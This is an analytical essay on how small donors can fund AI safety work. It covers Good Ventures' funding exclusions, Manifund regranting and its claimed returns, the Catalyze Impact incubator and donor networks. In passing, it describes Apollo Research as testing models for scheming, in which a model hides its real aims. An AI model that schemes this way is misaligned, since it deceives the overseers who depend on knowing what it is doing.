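The change from fixed grants to matching mattered to small donors. With fixed grants, as Zhang and Parikh acknowledged, an extra dollar from the public could lead Open Philanthropy to give the fund a dollar less. With matching, each dollar brought in two more, but Open Philanthropy would otherwise have kept that $2 for other grants, so the donor's dollar was not worth $3. If those other grants did 80% as much good per dollar as the fund's, moving $2 to the fund added 40 cents' worth of good, and the donor's dollar was worth $1.40.

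By 13 September, two weeks after the appeal, donors had given or firmly promised about $1.1 million, which matching raised to $3.3 million. Zhang updated the post to say that the fund was no longer very short of money for the period, though it could still use more. A donor who read the appeal in August and gave in December was therefore filling a much smaller gap than the appeal described.

### What Good Ventures gave up in 2024

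The next gap opened when Good Ventures announced, in *An update from Good Ventures*, that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and by default enter no new causes in the near term. These sub-causes accounted for less than 5% of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation had stretched its leaders too thin and wanted fewer strategies that they felt more committed to. It made the decision itself, without attributing it to Open Philanthropy's staff, and acknowledged that it was probably leaving significant opportunities to others.

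Moskovitz told forum readers that attention, energy and political influence were scarcer for him than capital. Funding gaps usually arise because a foundation lacks money, and it will fill them when its budget grows. But a foundation that does not want to be held responsible for work on a subject may leave it unfunded however rich it becomes.

Neither organisation published a full list of these subjects with the announcement, so small donors first had to find out what they were. Open Philanthropy named one example, research on whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally, and readers pieced together others from what grantees reported. In the EA Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures ...*, one contributor thought the research group Rethink Priorities had lost significant money for work on AI sentience, but called this speculative. Another reported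 Oliver Habryka's statement that his organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, had lost its support. Lightcone runs LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers publish.

Habryka believed that Open Philanthropy avoided policy work even slightly to the right of the political centre. Its staff member lukeprog replied in *lukeprog's quick takes* that Good Ventures had ruled out funding only some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy on AI, and that the limits were fuzzy and might change. Participants in the thread offered a Norwegian think tank and an American group's immigration research as counterexamples, but neither involved American AI policy. Another forum user told lukeprog that such limits should be public because someone who learns that the main funder won't fund a subject might decide to earn money and fund it themselves.

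### Todd's case for other donors

In December 2024, Todd argued in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that these exclusions had created unusually good openings. He had just advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund on its grants, as one of its recommenders, and had seen what it could not afford to fund.

According to Todd, Good Ventures had stopped funding several kinds of work, including Republican-leaning think tanks such as the Foundation for American Innovation, outreach to high-school students, and research on AI sentience or on how to regulate explosive economic growth. He also named the rationality community, a movement that grew up around LessWrong and is devoted to better reasoning. He counted MIRI in this group, although Open Philanthropy was still supporting it in 2020.

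Other work lacked money for different reasons. More than twenty think tanks outside the United States did not want to appear under American influence. Foundations cannot contribute to political campaigns. Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire staff for technical safety, so Todd suspected that it gave too little there. It had also judged some organisations to be below its bar for funding, including most of those in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how goal-directed systems reason. Todd thought such judgements would sometimes be wrong.

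He argued separately for giving to groups that Good Ventures did support. Many received about 80% of their philanthropic income from it, and he thought a donor who helped diversify their funding could do somewhat more good per dollar than Good Ventures. FTX's collapse had just shown what can happen to grantees when a funder disappears. But a single gift changes the proportions very little. If a group has raised $1 million, including $800,000 from one foundation, a $10,000 gift lowers the foundation's share from 80% to about 79%. Other donors would have to give $600,000 more to lower it to half, assuming the foundation's grant stayed the same. The benefit depends on many people giving, and in most years a donor cannot tell whether the others will.

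The opportunities best suited to modest budgets were those that Open Philanthropy might miss. It had limited staff, and Todd thought it could easily overlook new organisations that needed less than $250,000, grants to individuals, and urgent requests. He suggested that smaller donors act as "angel donors", finding promising groups early and later passing them on to Open Philanthropy to expand. Zhang and Parikh cited the Long-Term Future Fund's $316,000 grant to an early version of ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, which grew into an established programme. This one success does not show how new organisations have fared in general, and the two managers cautioned that the work behind any particular grant on their list would quite probably have been funded elsewhere in some form.

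### How much higher the bar was

Todd estimated that organisations in the neglected categories faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. If that estimate is right and the comparison is with Good Ventures' bar, a $10,000 gift to the best of these organisations did as much good as $15,000 to $30,000 of Good Ventures' least valuable spending.

He did not explain how he reached this guess. As a recommender, he knew first-hand which projects were turned down in the round, but he had to judge from outside how good a project could be and still be rejected by Good Ventures. His other guess, that these organisations could access only about 25% of the philanthropic capital, allows a rough check of this one.

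Suppose they therefore had a quarter of the money that comparable groups had, and that the value of an extra dollar is proportional to 1 ÷ (budget)^*e*, where a larger *e* means that returns fall faster as the budget grows. An extra dollar given to them would then be worth 4^*e* times as much as one given to a comparable group. That multiple is about 1.5 at *e* = 0.3, 2 at 0.5, and about 3 at 0.8. It reaches 4 at *e* = 1, where each doubling of the budget adds the same amount of good. Todd's range thus fits returns that fall at a moderate rate.

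The check shows only that his two guesses are compatible. Having access to a quarter of the capital does not necessarily mean receiving a quarter of the money. Donors outside Good Ventures could concentrate on the excluded groups, which would lower the multiple, or spread their gifts across the whole field, which would raise it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund did some of both, giving to the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy was not funding at the time, and to SecureBio, which works on biological risks. Todd would have been happy to see SecureBio get $1 million instead of $250,000.

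The round provides some independent evidence that funding was scarce. The fund aimed to allocate $5 million to $15 million, found enough good applications to allocate more than $19 million, and still left funding gaps. It also published a list of organisations that would have received more if it had had another $5 million or $10 million, though Todd warned that the recommenders had put less effort into the list.

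Even an accurate multiple would not apply directly to an individual donor. The recommenders measured the bar by their own view of the work, so a donor who thinks agent foundations is unpromising has no reason to fund it just because it is short of money. The advantage also depends on how well the donor chooses grants. If the true multiple is 2 but the donor's picks do half as much good as the recommenders' would, the advantage disappears.

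### Specialising in one cause

A member of Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team made a related case in a personal capacity. They argued that small gifts do more than free the foundation's money for other uses, because its staff keep finding good projects that it and other funders cannot support, or cannot support in time. These included some policy advocacy and research on the moral status of AI. The staff member disclosed that several senior colleagues had disagreed. The staff member had given nothing that year because they were saving for a five-figure gift that they expected to have a chance to make within a few years.

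The staff member also argued that a person who thinks AI risk is the most pressing problem should give only to that cause. Open Philanthropy divides its money among several causes, partly because it is unsure which moral outlook is right. The staff member thought dividing money this way made sense for a foundation or a whole movement but much less for one person, just as few people should hold several part-time jobs in different fields.

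Budget size matters here mainly because of diminishing returns. Suppose a donor expects $1,000 to do 10 units of good in AI safety and 7 in global health. A $10,000 gift is too small to use up the best opportunities in either cause, so giving it all to AI safety would do 100 units of good and splitting it evenly would do 85. A foundation with $500 million may use up those opportunities. Once its next $1,000 in AI safety would do less than 7 units of good, it should start giving to global health.

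That calculation needs a common unit, and moral uncertainty makes it hard to settle on one. A donor may not know how to weigh a child's life saved this year against a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction, and may doubt that any exchange rate between them is right. Such a donor can reasonably give each outlook a share of the budget. The staff member replied that uncertainty about both the facts and the ethics is compatible with specialising, and that a donor who splits to keep up morale or set an example should recognise how much expected good they may give up. That reply is persuasive only if the donor is willing to compare the causes by expected value. Even then, it supports giving to whichever single cause the donor ranks first, which need not be AI safety.

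### Independent money and the same advisers

Most of the people who described these gaps had a stake in them. Zhang and Parikh were raising money for their own fund. Habryka, who also managed grants for it, called the next $1.3 million among the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker, and some of that money was to come from Open Philanthropy's match. He also ran Lightcone, one of the organisations that Todd later listed as short of money. Todd recommended several groups that had just received grants from the round he advised. But these people also see the applications, so a donor cannot simply discount their views. Todd advised donors to ask around for criticism of an organisation before giving to it.

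Donors who want to diversify the field's funding may still rely on the same few people's judgement. Todd suggested that donors who wanted a quick choice follow recommendations from Open Philanthropy's staff or use Longview's fund, and that those with $250,000 or more a year to give contact Open Philanthropy. An Open Philanthropy employee chaired the Long-Term Future Fund until 2023. Campos and Schiff report an outside criticism that AI safety is a "near-monoculture" and trace part of this to the rationality community. A gift guided by these advisers can make a charity less dependent on a single funder, but it does little to correct a mistake the advisers share.

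Reliance on one funder can also discourage criticism. Zhang and Parikh wanted small projects to be able to disagree with Open Philanthropy without fearing for their future funding. Writing for Open Philanthropy, lukeprog hoped that several funders the size of Good Ventures would eventually support work on AI risk, each with different strengths. He added that the foundation's refusals often reflected its priorities that quarter rather than a judgment of the work.

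Having more funders also raises the risk that a harmful project gets funded, because only one of them has to approve it. If ten funders judge independently and each has a 5% chance of mistaking such a project for a good one, the chance that at least one funds it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A small donor who finds a project that several grantmakers have rejected should therefore ask why before treating it as a neglected opportunity.

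### Which gaps remain in late 2026

In October 2025 Good Ventures relaxed some of its exclusions. It became willing to consider research on the moral status of AI again, along with a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case, and some other small areas such as research on humanity's long-run future. A donation to these areas is now more likely to replace money Good Ventures would have given than it was when Todd wrote. The announcement did not mention the rationality community or high-school outreach, so donors have no public reason to think Good Ventures has reversed its decision to stop funding them.

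Of these areas, technical safety research has changed most. Todd suspected that it was short of funding because Open Philanthropy could not hire enough grantmakers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has since sharply expanded its commitments, as the Resolution grant shows, so large, established projects no longer face that shortage. Legal limits still keep foundations out of election campaigns, and a European think tank that avoids American money has as much reason to do so as before. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, could provide some of the non-American funding such think tanks need.

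The field now depends less on one source of money. The mid-2026 bulletin's rough figures imply that Coefficient Giving's share of funding fell between 2025 and 2026, though it still supplies more than half. The number of donors has grown faster than the number of independent judges of what to fund. A Forbes article listed on Good Ventures' *In the News* page describes Tuna and Moskovitz as working to turn Open Philanthropy into a vehicle for several donors, and other donors now give through it on its staff's advice.

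Todd's multiple is not a reliable estimate for 2026. The advantage of giving to the excluded groups would be larger if Coefficient Giving now accepts weaker projects because it has more to spend, and smaller if newer funders now support the best of those groups. No one has published an updated estimate that shows how it was calculated.

Small and urgent grants remain the clearest gap. Coefficient Giving's average grant in 2025 was far above Todd's figure of $250,000, and staff time still limits its work. Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund serve applicants who need far less, so a donor no longer has to find a $20,000 project alone. But both rely on outside donors for their grant money, and a shortage of donations affected the Long-Term Future Fund's applicants in 2023.

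## New organisations compared with established ones, 2023 to 2026

Many of the small, urgent grants that large funders miss go to organisations that have barely formed, such as two researchers with a plan or a newsletter its founder funds through consulting work. These groups have no track record and may well fail, but a few thousand dollars at the right moment can determine whether they start. Established organisations are easier to judge because they have staff, published work and past funders who can answer questions. Other donors can see this too, so someone else may fund them if the small donor does not.

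A simple formula puts the two kinds of gift on one scale:

expected value = chance of success × value if the group succeeds × share of that value that would not have happened without the gift

The last term is counterfactual impact written as a fraction. A convenient unit of value is a dollar of ordinary AI safety grants. In that unit, a $10,000 gift with an expected value of $20,000 is expected to do twice as much good as an ordinary $10,000 grant. The value of a new group's success has to exclude what its later funders could have achieved by spending their money elsewhere.

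### One gift of $10,000, worked two ways

In a hypothetical example, a new group needs $50,000 to start, and five donors give $10,000 each. The group has a 10% chance of becoming a useful organisation whose work is worth $1 million. It cannot start without all five gifts, so each donor takes a fifth of the credit. The expected value of each gift is 0.10 × $1,000,000 × 0.20, or $20,000.

If an established group spends $2 million a year and has a 95% chance of carrying out plans worth $3 million, a gift of $10,000 pays for 0.5% of those plans. The gift's expected value is then 0.95 × $3,000,000 × 0.005, or $14,250.

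If there is an 80% chance that another funder would have paid instead, the counterfactual shares fall to 4% and 0.1%, and the two gifts are worth $4,000 and $2,850 at the groups themselves. The funder that would have paid still has its $10,000 to spend on ordinary grants, which adds an expected $8,000 to each total.

| Assumptions | New group | Established group |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would pay | $20,000 | $14,250 |
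| 80% chance that another funder would pay | $12,000 | $10,850 |
| Nobody else would pay, but success is less likely (5% for the new group, 90% for the established one) | $10,000 | $13,500 |

The case for funding the new group depends on its chance of success. Halving that chance eliminates the group's advantage over an ordinary grant, and few donors can tell a 5% chance from a 10% chance by reading a proposal. A donor can estimate the established group's chance of success to within a few points, and an error of that size changes little. The case for funding that group depends mostly on who else would fund it.

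A donor considering a new group therefore needs information about its founders, which usually means knowing them or knowing someone who does. Regranting is one way to get that information.

### How regranting works

In a regranting programme, selected individuals receive a budget and make grants from it using their own judgement. Manifund has run one for AI safety every year since 2023. Thirteen regrantors gave away $2 million in 2025. For 2026, Manifund planned to give at least ten to fifteen people an initial $100,000 each, and more to those making exciting grants (Manifund, 2026).

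A grant often begins with a public proposal in which the applicants describe the project, the team's record, how the work could do harm, and any other funding they have or have sought. A regrantor who likes the proposal commits a sum and usually posts a short explanation. Other regrantors and members of the public can add money, and Manifund handles the payment. Regrantors also approach people who have not applied. Neel Nanda, for example, asked the research group Forethought to submit a proposal and then gave it $200,000.

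The Long-Term Future Fund's managers pool their scores, but in this system one enthusiastic person is enough to get a project funded. That makes decisions faster and gives unusual projects a better chance, but one person's misjudgement can also get a bad project funded.

Manifund mainly argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows a few opportunities that nobody else has noticed and funds those first. Joel Becker, who started as a regrantor in 2023, broadly agrees in *Some fun lessons I learned as a junior regrantor*. He expects the quality of a regrantor's choices to fall faster with volume than a central fund's would, because one person hears of only so many projects. If he is right, early results from small budgets will overstate how well the system would work with larger ones.

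Becker had expected to find good projects through his large professional network, but only one of his eight grants came from asking his contacts for recommendations. He suspected that $50,000 was too little to attract plans for new organisations. He passed over some projects he liked because he thought grantmakers with more expertise could assess them more easily, and those grantmakers funded all of them.

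### The record so far

Manifund's dashboard *Where regrantors give* lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors to 201 projects, totalling $5.1 million, or about $15,000 a grant. In the latest cycle, from spring 2025 to mid-2026, roughly three-quarters of the 146 grants were for $10,000 or less. Many individual donors could give that much themselves, so the regrantors' main advantage over them is knowledge.

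Regrantors also fund groups that already have work to show. Three such groups, Forethought, Lightcone Infrastructure and Apart Research (which runs research hackathons and fellowships), together received $615,000 in that cycle, nearly a third of the total.

Manifund's case for the programme nevertheless rests on early grants to groups that later grew. The early grants to four of these groups were very different from one another. Timaeus studied how structure forms inside AI models as they learn. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model hides its real aims. Neuronpedia provides software for examining the inner workings of AI models, and ChinaTalk is a publication about China and AI.

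| Recipient | Regrants | Other early funding | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | $143,000, August 2023 | About $455,000 later in 2023 | Merged into Resolution |
| Apollo Research | $335,000, August to December 2023 | $2 million before the regrants | Around forty staff |
| Neuronpedia | $2,500, July 2023 | None before the regrant | Tools in use at Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| ChinaTalk | $38,000, September 2023 to August 2024 | No outside funding before the regrants | Five full-time staff |

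The grant to Apollo is the weakest example of a gift that decided whether something existed, because Apollo had already launched in May 2023 with eight people and money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Manifund itself calls the grant less exciting for that reason, but still estimates a tenfold return, based on its guess that Apollo raised about $20 million from investors in 2026.

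ChinaTalk is a better example. It ran part-time on $35,000 a year, and its founder, Jordan Schneider, supported himself with paid consulting. Regrants from Becker and Evan Hubinger let him spend less time consulting. Becker later found that most of the projects he had funded went on to receive significant money from others, but ChinaTalk was the notable exception, so no other funder was about to step in. Its larger funders, including Coefficient Giving, came later. ChinaTalk would probably have survived without the regrants, but as a smaller publication.

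Neuronpedia's $2,500 was its first funding. It was then a game, and its founder later turned it into research software, so the regrantors were backing him more than his plan. A separate $25,000 went to Joseph Bloom, who had spent six months as an independent researcher and went on to build a widely used software library for the same kind of work. Lightspeed Grants, a funding round financed largely by Jaan Tallinn, also recommended $52,000 for Bloom's project later that year.

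One of the smallest gifts best fits a modest budget. In October 2023 Becker paid $7,200 for five weeks of work by Robert Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious. Long had been unsure whether to ask AI companies for the access he needed, and Becker says Long would not have asked for funding either without Becker's encouragement. No other donor was competing to make the grant, because nobody else knew about the opportunity. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and assessed the welfare of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

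### Did $143,000 grow 53-fold?

Manifund makes its boldest claim in *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026), which treats Timaeus as if it had been a startup and its donors investors.

Timaeus raised $599,700 in 2023, including $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors. In June 2026 it announced that it was merging into Resolution, which then received $160 million from Coefficient Giving. Manifund credits Timaeus with 20% of that grant, or $32 million, which is about 53 times what Timaeus raised in 2023. At that multiple, the regrantors' $143,000 "stake" would now be worth $7.6 million, more than the whole regranting budget of $5.2 million up to then.

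Manifund says it assumes that all gifts in a calendar year count as one funding round and that the group sells the same share of its "impact equity" every year. Impact equity is an imaginary ownership stake in the good an organisation does, which donors cannot cash in.

Even on these terms, the answer depends heavily on how much credit Timaeus receives and whether conditional funding is counted. Resolution drew its founding team from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, and Manifund thinks about half came from each. Manifund credited Timaeus with 20% to be conservative, since Geoffrey Irving, who came from the institute, may deserve much of the credit. Coefficient Giving describes the grant as support for a new organisation led by Irving and does not mention Timaeus. The $160 million also includes the $52 million that is still conditional.

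Dilution also matters, because early investors' stakes shrink when a startup sells new shares. If Timaeus and then Resolution had issued new shares worth a fifth of the organisation in each of 2024, 2025 and 2026, the 2023 donors would have kept 0.8³, or about 51%, of their original stake.

| Version of the calculation | Multiple | Value of the $143,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 53 | $7.6 million |
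| Timaeus credited with 50% | 133 | $19.1 million |
| Timaeus credited with 10% | 27 | $3.8 million |
| Only the $108 million base grant counted | 36 | $5.2 million |
| Dilution by a fifth in each later year | 27 | $3.9 million |
| Base grant only, with dilution | 18 | $2.6 million |

Every version gives a large multiple, so the exact number matters less than the fact that the calculation measures money raised, which is a cost of research and not a result. If Resolution spends $160 million and learns nothing useful, the multiple will still be 53. A group that solved an important problem on a small budget and then closed would score close to zero.

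Fundraising is some evidence of quality, since Coefficient Giving examined the team before committing so much. But the size of a grant also depends on how much the funder has to spend. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety are on course to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, so a group that only kept its share of that budget would show a sixfold "return".

The charge that Manifund picked its winners in hindsight is correct. Staff asked an AI model, Claude, to rank all past regrants and used six of its top eight as their list of successes. Manifund replies that a few successes can justify a whole programme, which is right in principle. If one grant really did more good than $5.2 million spent elsewhere, the programme would have been worthwhile even if the other 200 projects had all failed.

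Hindsight is a bigger problem for someone deciding what to fund next, who cannot go back and fund Timaeus in 2023. Suppose that donor had spread a gift across all the programme's grants in proportion to their size. Adding Manifund's values for Timaeus ($7.6 million) and Apollo (about $3.4 million), and counting every other project as zero, gives about $11 million on $5.1 million of grants, a multiple of about 2. Including other successes would raise that multiple, but it is a much better guide than 53 to what an average dollar achieved on Manifund's own measure.

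### What would have happened to Timaeus anyway

The third term of the formula weakens the claim most. When Timaeus asked for money on Manifund in 2023, it had not secured any funding, but it had already applied to Lightspeed and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with similar, broader plans. Both applications succeeded. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) recorded $426,000 for Timaeus from its own round and $29,400 through Lightspeed, together more than three times what Manifund's regrantors gave.

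Those funders also considered each other's decisions. Lightspeed set its grant amounts first, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund used them to avoid giving any applicant too much. When Timaeus launched in October 2023, it said it could use another $500,000, and it received $455,400. If the regrantors had given nothing, the other funders might well have given more.

Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland makes a more modest claim for the regrant than Manifund does. He told Manifund that it was the group's first research funding and let the team "start months earlier than we otherwise would have". If the gain was three months, that is about 9% of the 34 months between the first gift and the merger. A gift with that effect can still be excellent value, but it achieves much less than one that creates an organisation.

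Besides saving time, the early money may have helped Timaeus win the larger grants. It let Timaeus hire researchers and announce itself before those grants arrived, and a working team is easier to fund than a plan. Nobody outside those funding rounds can tell how much this affected the decision. Manifund also argues that speed matters more in AI safety than in other fields, because in one forecast, AI 2040, the leading AI company is only three months ahead when it automates its own research. Three months of interpretability research in 2023 would matter as much only if the head start lasted through all the work that followed.

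About a year after the first gift, Timaeus asked on Manifund for $670,000 to carry out four projects. It received $80,680, nearly all from two gifts of $50,000 and $30,000. Hoogland (2026) reported that the team never attempted one project and did not build the detector it had proposed in another, though someone outside the group later completed similar work. A third project contributed to a study that the team did not publish, and the fourth led to a position paper and a conference paper. Grants from the UK AI Security Institute, Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for most of the group's work in that period. The people and ideas were much the same as in 2023, but the group now had other funders, so each extra dollar probably made less difference.

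Timaeus also illustrates the giver's dilemma, which Manifund calls "funder chicken". A reader of Manifund's post suggested that a small donor could quickly give a group $50,000, and if a large funder later gave the same group $500,000, $50,000 of that would go to repaying the donor, who could then fund another new group. This would give small donors a reason to seek out projects that a large funder is likely to support, which they now have a reason to avoid. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants are similar. They pay promising applicants before the main round ends and count towards the final amount. Individuals who give early to a group outside such a scheme are not repaid.

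### Eleven organisations from one incubator

Manifund chose its examples after the fact. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit that helps people found AI safety organisations, offers a fairer test because it set its targets in advance. Its *AI Safety Research Organization Incubator Pilot Program* proposed three months of training and support for up to 20 people in early 2024, at a cost of $635,000. Catalyze Impact expected at least 30% of the resulting organisations to raise more than $1 million each within a year. It also hoped for at least four papers at leading conferences within two years, and wanted three in five participants to find a co-founder and still be working with them four months after the programme.

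Catalyze was itself a new organisation that relied on small gifts. It received $30,000 from Lightspeed. It also raised about $16,000 through Manifund, and spent that mainly on salaries while it looked for more funding. It eventually raised about $130,000 for a reduced version of the programme, which ran from November 2024 to February 2025 with eleven organisations. The table combines information from Catalyze Impact's introduction of those organisations and its later report on the pilot.

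| Organisation | Planned work | Sum sought | Funding named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Leadership Collective | Fellowships for staff at AI companies | $264,000 for six months | Seed money for a communications project, amount not given |
| Aintelope | Safety methods modelled on biology | 475,000, currency not given | None |
| Anchor Research | Tests of AI agents that run for days or weeks | $50,000 to $200,000 | None |
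| Live Theory | New research methods that use AI | $100,000 to $500,000 | None |
| Luthien | Software to control AI systems in use | $500,000 | Nearly $190,000 |
| Lyra Research | Automated safety research | $100,000 | See Coordinal, below |
| More Light | Protection for whistleblowers at AI companies | About $700,000 | None |
| Netholabs | Emulation of animal brains | Investment, sum not given | None |
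| TamperSec | Tamper-proof boxes for AI hardware | Up to $2 million | Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, amounts not given |
| Wiser Human | Tests of safeguards on AI agents | $400,000 | $15,000 |
| Unnamed company | Tools to automate safety research | $400,000 | See Coordinal, below |

Two of the cohort's eleven plans seem to have merged within months, when Ronak Mehta of Lyra Research and Jacques Thibodeau of the unnamed company together founded Coordinal Research, which raised $110,000. Cecilia Callas, who had planned fellowships for employees of AI companies, later described her organisation as a communications project. Such changes are normal in a new venture, but they mean an early donor may end up funding something quite different from the proposal they read.

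In its report on the pilot, Catalyze Impact named Luthien, Coordinal and Wiser Human as promising examples. If these were among the strongest early results, they were modest. Luthien raised 38% of what it had asked for, and Wiser Human less than 4%. However, these figures cover only the first few months, and a group that has raised $15,000 by spring can raise much more by the following winter.

To meet the 30% target, four of the eleven would have had to pass $1 million within a year. By March 2026 Catalyze had incubated about 15 organisations and said that most had raised six or seven figures, according to the copy of its website in Longterm Wiki's *The Program*. This doesn't show whether the target was met, because "six or seven figures" covers everything from $100,000 to just under $10 million, and the statement combines the first cohort with later groups. It also doesn't include the number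 that have closed. A donor considering a Catalyze group could ask for a list of the first eleven that shows which still pay anyone to work on the original problem.

Seven of the eleven organisations had a single named founder when Catalyze introduced them, although finding a co-founder was one of the programme's main purposes. Participants estimated that the programme had helped them found their organisations about 11 months sooner on average, and 85% rated the in-person phase as at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with the time. These are the opinions of people who had just received mentoring and introductions to funders. An independent evaluation would need to follow all eleven organisations, including those that Catalyze did not choose as examples.

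Catalyze had itself rated the likelihood that a significant portion of its organisations would fail to have a big impact as "medium - high". That is the right expectation for any donor to a new group. A donor who gives $10,000 to one organisation with a 10% chance of success will probably achieve nothing that year. Splitting the money among five such groups raises the chance of at least one success to 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), if their outcomes are independent. The expected value stays the same as long as $2,000 is enough to make a difference to each group, which it may not be.

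### The case for groups with a record

Donors have to guess much less about an established organisation than about a new group, which can offer only a plan and references. Apart Research (2025), for example, reports 45 hackathons with more than 5,000 participants, 105 research fellows, 22 peer-reviewed publications and 30 placements at other organisations. These figures are Apart's own and do not measure what the participants would have done without it, but a donor can read the papers and contact some of the fellows.

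The donor's own time is also a cost. At $50 an hour, forty hours spent investigating a new group cost $2,000, a fifth of a $10,000 gift, while five hours on an established one cost $250. The new group must be substantially better to justify the extra effort, unless the donor already knows the founders or enjoys the work.

Even organised grantmakers struggle to evaluate proposals, and a donor working alone in their spare time is in a weaker position. *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025) describes a grants programme, run by the author of the blog Astral Codex Ten, that covers many causes besides AI. The programme funded 42 of 654 applications. It turned down some good ideas because nobody could evaluate them in enough depth.

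The usual objection to funding established groups is that they do not need the money, and this is true of some. FAR.AI, a research organisation, secured more than $30 million in commitments in 2025 from Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and others, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). A $10,000 gift is about 1/3,000 of that sum, and several large funders are already watching for gaps in its funding.

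Despite its good record, Apart was about to run out of funding in mid-2025 and appealed on Manifund. It raised about $135,000, including $100,000 that Richard Ngo allocated from his regranting budget. Gavin Leech, another regrantor, wrote that several other organisations that introduce newcomers to AI safety, as Apart does, struggle to get money from institutions. If a group like this closes for lack of a few months' funding, the field loses a trained team and working programmes, which cost far more to rebuild than to keep. In that situation, a gift has both a high chance of success and a high counterfactual share, which is rare.

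Lightcone is in a similar position for a different reason, which is that it lost Good Ventures' support. Four regrantors gave it $135,000 in the latest cycle. Two of them, who both disclosed ties to Lightcone, said it has trouble raising money from the usual funders. Forethought received $365,000 from five regrantors, one of whom thought it was at least somewhat short of funds.

For an established group, the most useful document is a budget that shows how many months of money remain and which funders have declined. Age is a poor guide to need, because a two-year-old organisation with a large backer may need outside money less than a ten-year-old one without a backer. Young groups that have survived their first year can also run short of money between grants. Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney, received $150,000 from Becker's budget in April 2026 as bridge funding, which keeps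 a team together until its next large grant.

### What a cost-effectiveness model can settle

A cost-effectiveness model of an AI safety programme divides the programme's cost by a countable result. If a training programme spends $1 million on 50 people and 40 of them go on to work in the field, the cost is $25,000 per researcher. But if only 12 of the 40 would otherwise have done something else, the programme has added 12 researchers at about $83,000 each. If the number is 4, the cost is $250,000 each.

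Building the model shows which assumption matters most. ML Alignment and Theory Scholars reports that 80% of its alumni have AI safety jobs, which corresponds to the 40 people in the example, but most of the answer depends on the step from 40 to 12 or 4. Donors can also use a model to compare two programmes that produce the same kind of result, or to rule out one that looks poor even on generous assumptions.

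Dividing one published figure by another can create false precision. Catalyze's original budget of $635,000 for 20 people would have cost $31,750 per place, or about $2,900 for each of the 11 months saved per founder. But that budget was for a programme that never ran in that form, and the 11 months are the founders' own guesses. The result also doesn't measure whether speeding up these particular organisations was worth anything.

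Every such model can measure only results like researchers trained, papers published or months saved. For the last step, from those results to a lower chance of catastrophe, the author must choose a number that no data can check, and two reasonable people may choose numbers a hundred times apart. Averages can also mislead. If one researcher in fifty does most of the valuable work, a programme that finds that person is better than one that trains twice as many people for the same money, but the second would rank higher on a count of researchers.

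Ryan Kidd, who co-directs ML Alignment and Theory Scholars and regrants through Manifund, has written that he knew of very little public impact analysis of AI safety organisations. He put some of his budget towards a project to produce more, which he expected to be hard, and left part of the cost to other donors because of his conflict of interest. Small donors could reasonably pay for this kind of study, since an organisation that depends on good results is badly placed to commission one.

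The most informative study would probably compare a programme's graduates with the applicants who narrowly missed a place, since training programmes and incubators keep lists of them. The difference in how many found similar jobs or founded similar groups within a year or two would give a rough estimate of the programme's counterfactual share, the term in the formula that donors otherwise have to guess. If the rejected applicants did about as well as the graduates, that share is small, however impressive the graduates are.

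## Donor networks and the sums they ask for, 2024 to 2026

Donor networks give individual donors some of the access that an incubator has to its founders and rejected applicants, which most donors would otherwise lack. They show members projects that need money, usually already vetted, and each member decides what to give. Some networks are advisory services with paid staff. Others are funding circles, in which donors study the same proposals and share their assessments. Most networks state an entry threshold, the amount a member should be able to give in a year.

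Donor networks that cover AI safety set giving thresholds from about $15,000 to $1 million. Someone who gives 10% of their income, as members of Giving What We Can pledge to do, has to earn about $150,000 a year to meet the lowest threshold and $1 million a year to meet the most common one, $100,000.

### A circle for donors of $15,000

Catalyze Impact, the incubator described above, announced its Seed Funding Circle in December 2024. The circle is for people and organisations able to give $15,000 or more a year to new AI safety nonprofits, but members are not required to give in any round. Catalyze Impact encouraged people to apply even if they were unsure whether they met its criteria.

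In each round, members see three to six proposals, mostly from groups that have been through Catalyze's own incubator. They can choose among the proposals themselves or defer to independent regrantors with expertise in AI safety. Catalyze planned about two rounds a year and expected each to take a member 2 to 10 hours. If a member's time is worth $50 an hour, a year in the circle takes $200 to $1,000 of their time, or between 1% and 7% of a $15,000 gift. A forty-hour investigation of one new group would take $2,000 of their time, twice the higher figure.

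Catalyze thinks that $50,000 to $300,000 from the circle can launch an organisation. If each member gives the threshold of $15,000 a year, four members can cover the bottom of that range and twenty can cover the top. Funding two rounds of three proposals, at $50,000 a proposal, would also use everything twenty such members give in a year. Unless some members give far more than the threshold, the circle can start only a few organisations a year, and each will need several donors.

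A separate Investor Network asks members to be able to invest $20,000 a year, again without requiring them to do so. It introduces venture capitalists and individual investors to young companies, most of which have never raised money from investors. Catalyze cited a forecast that the market for technology that makes AI safer to use and govern will reach $276 billion by 2030. If that forecast is right, ordinary investors will also want to fund many of these companies, which lowers the counterfactual impact of an early investment.

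There is little public information about how much money the circle has directed. Catalyze Impact said members of its network provided initial funding for "a number of" the eleven organisations in its pilot. Three of those groups reported raising about $315,000 between them in the first few months, but that total may include money from outside the circle. Catalyze was still recruiting in October 2025 and had incubated about 15 organisations by March 2026, so the circle's main source of proposals was still active. This does not establish that members have held a round since early 2025. Prospective members may want to ask when the last round took place and how much members gave in it.

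### Networks for $50,000 and above

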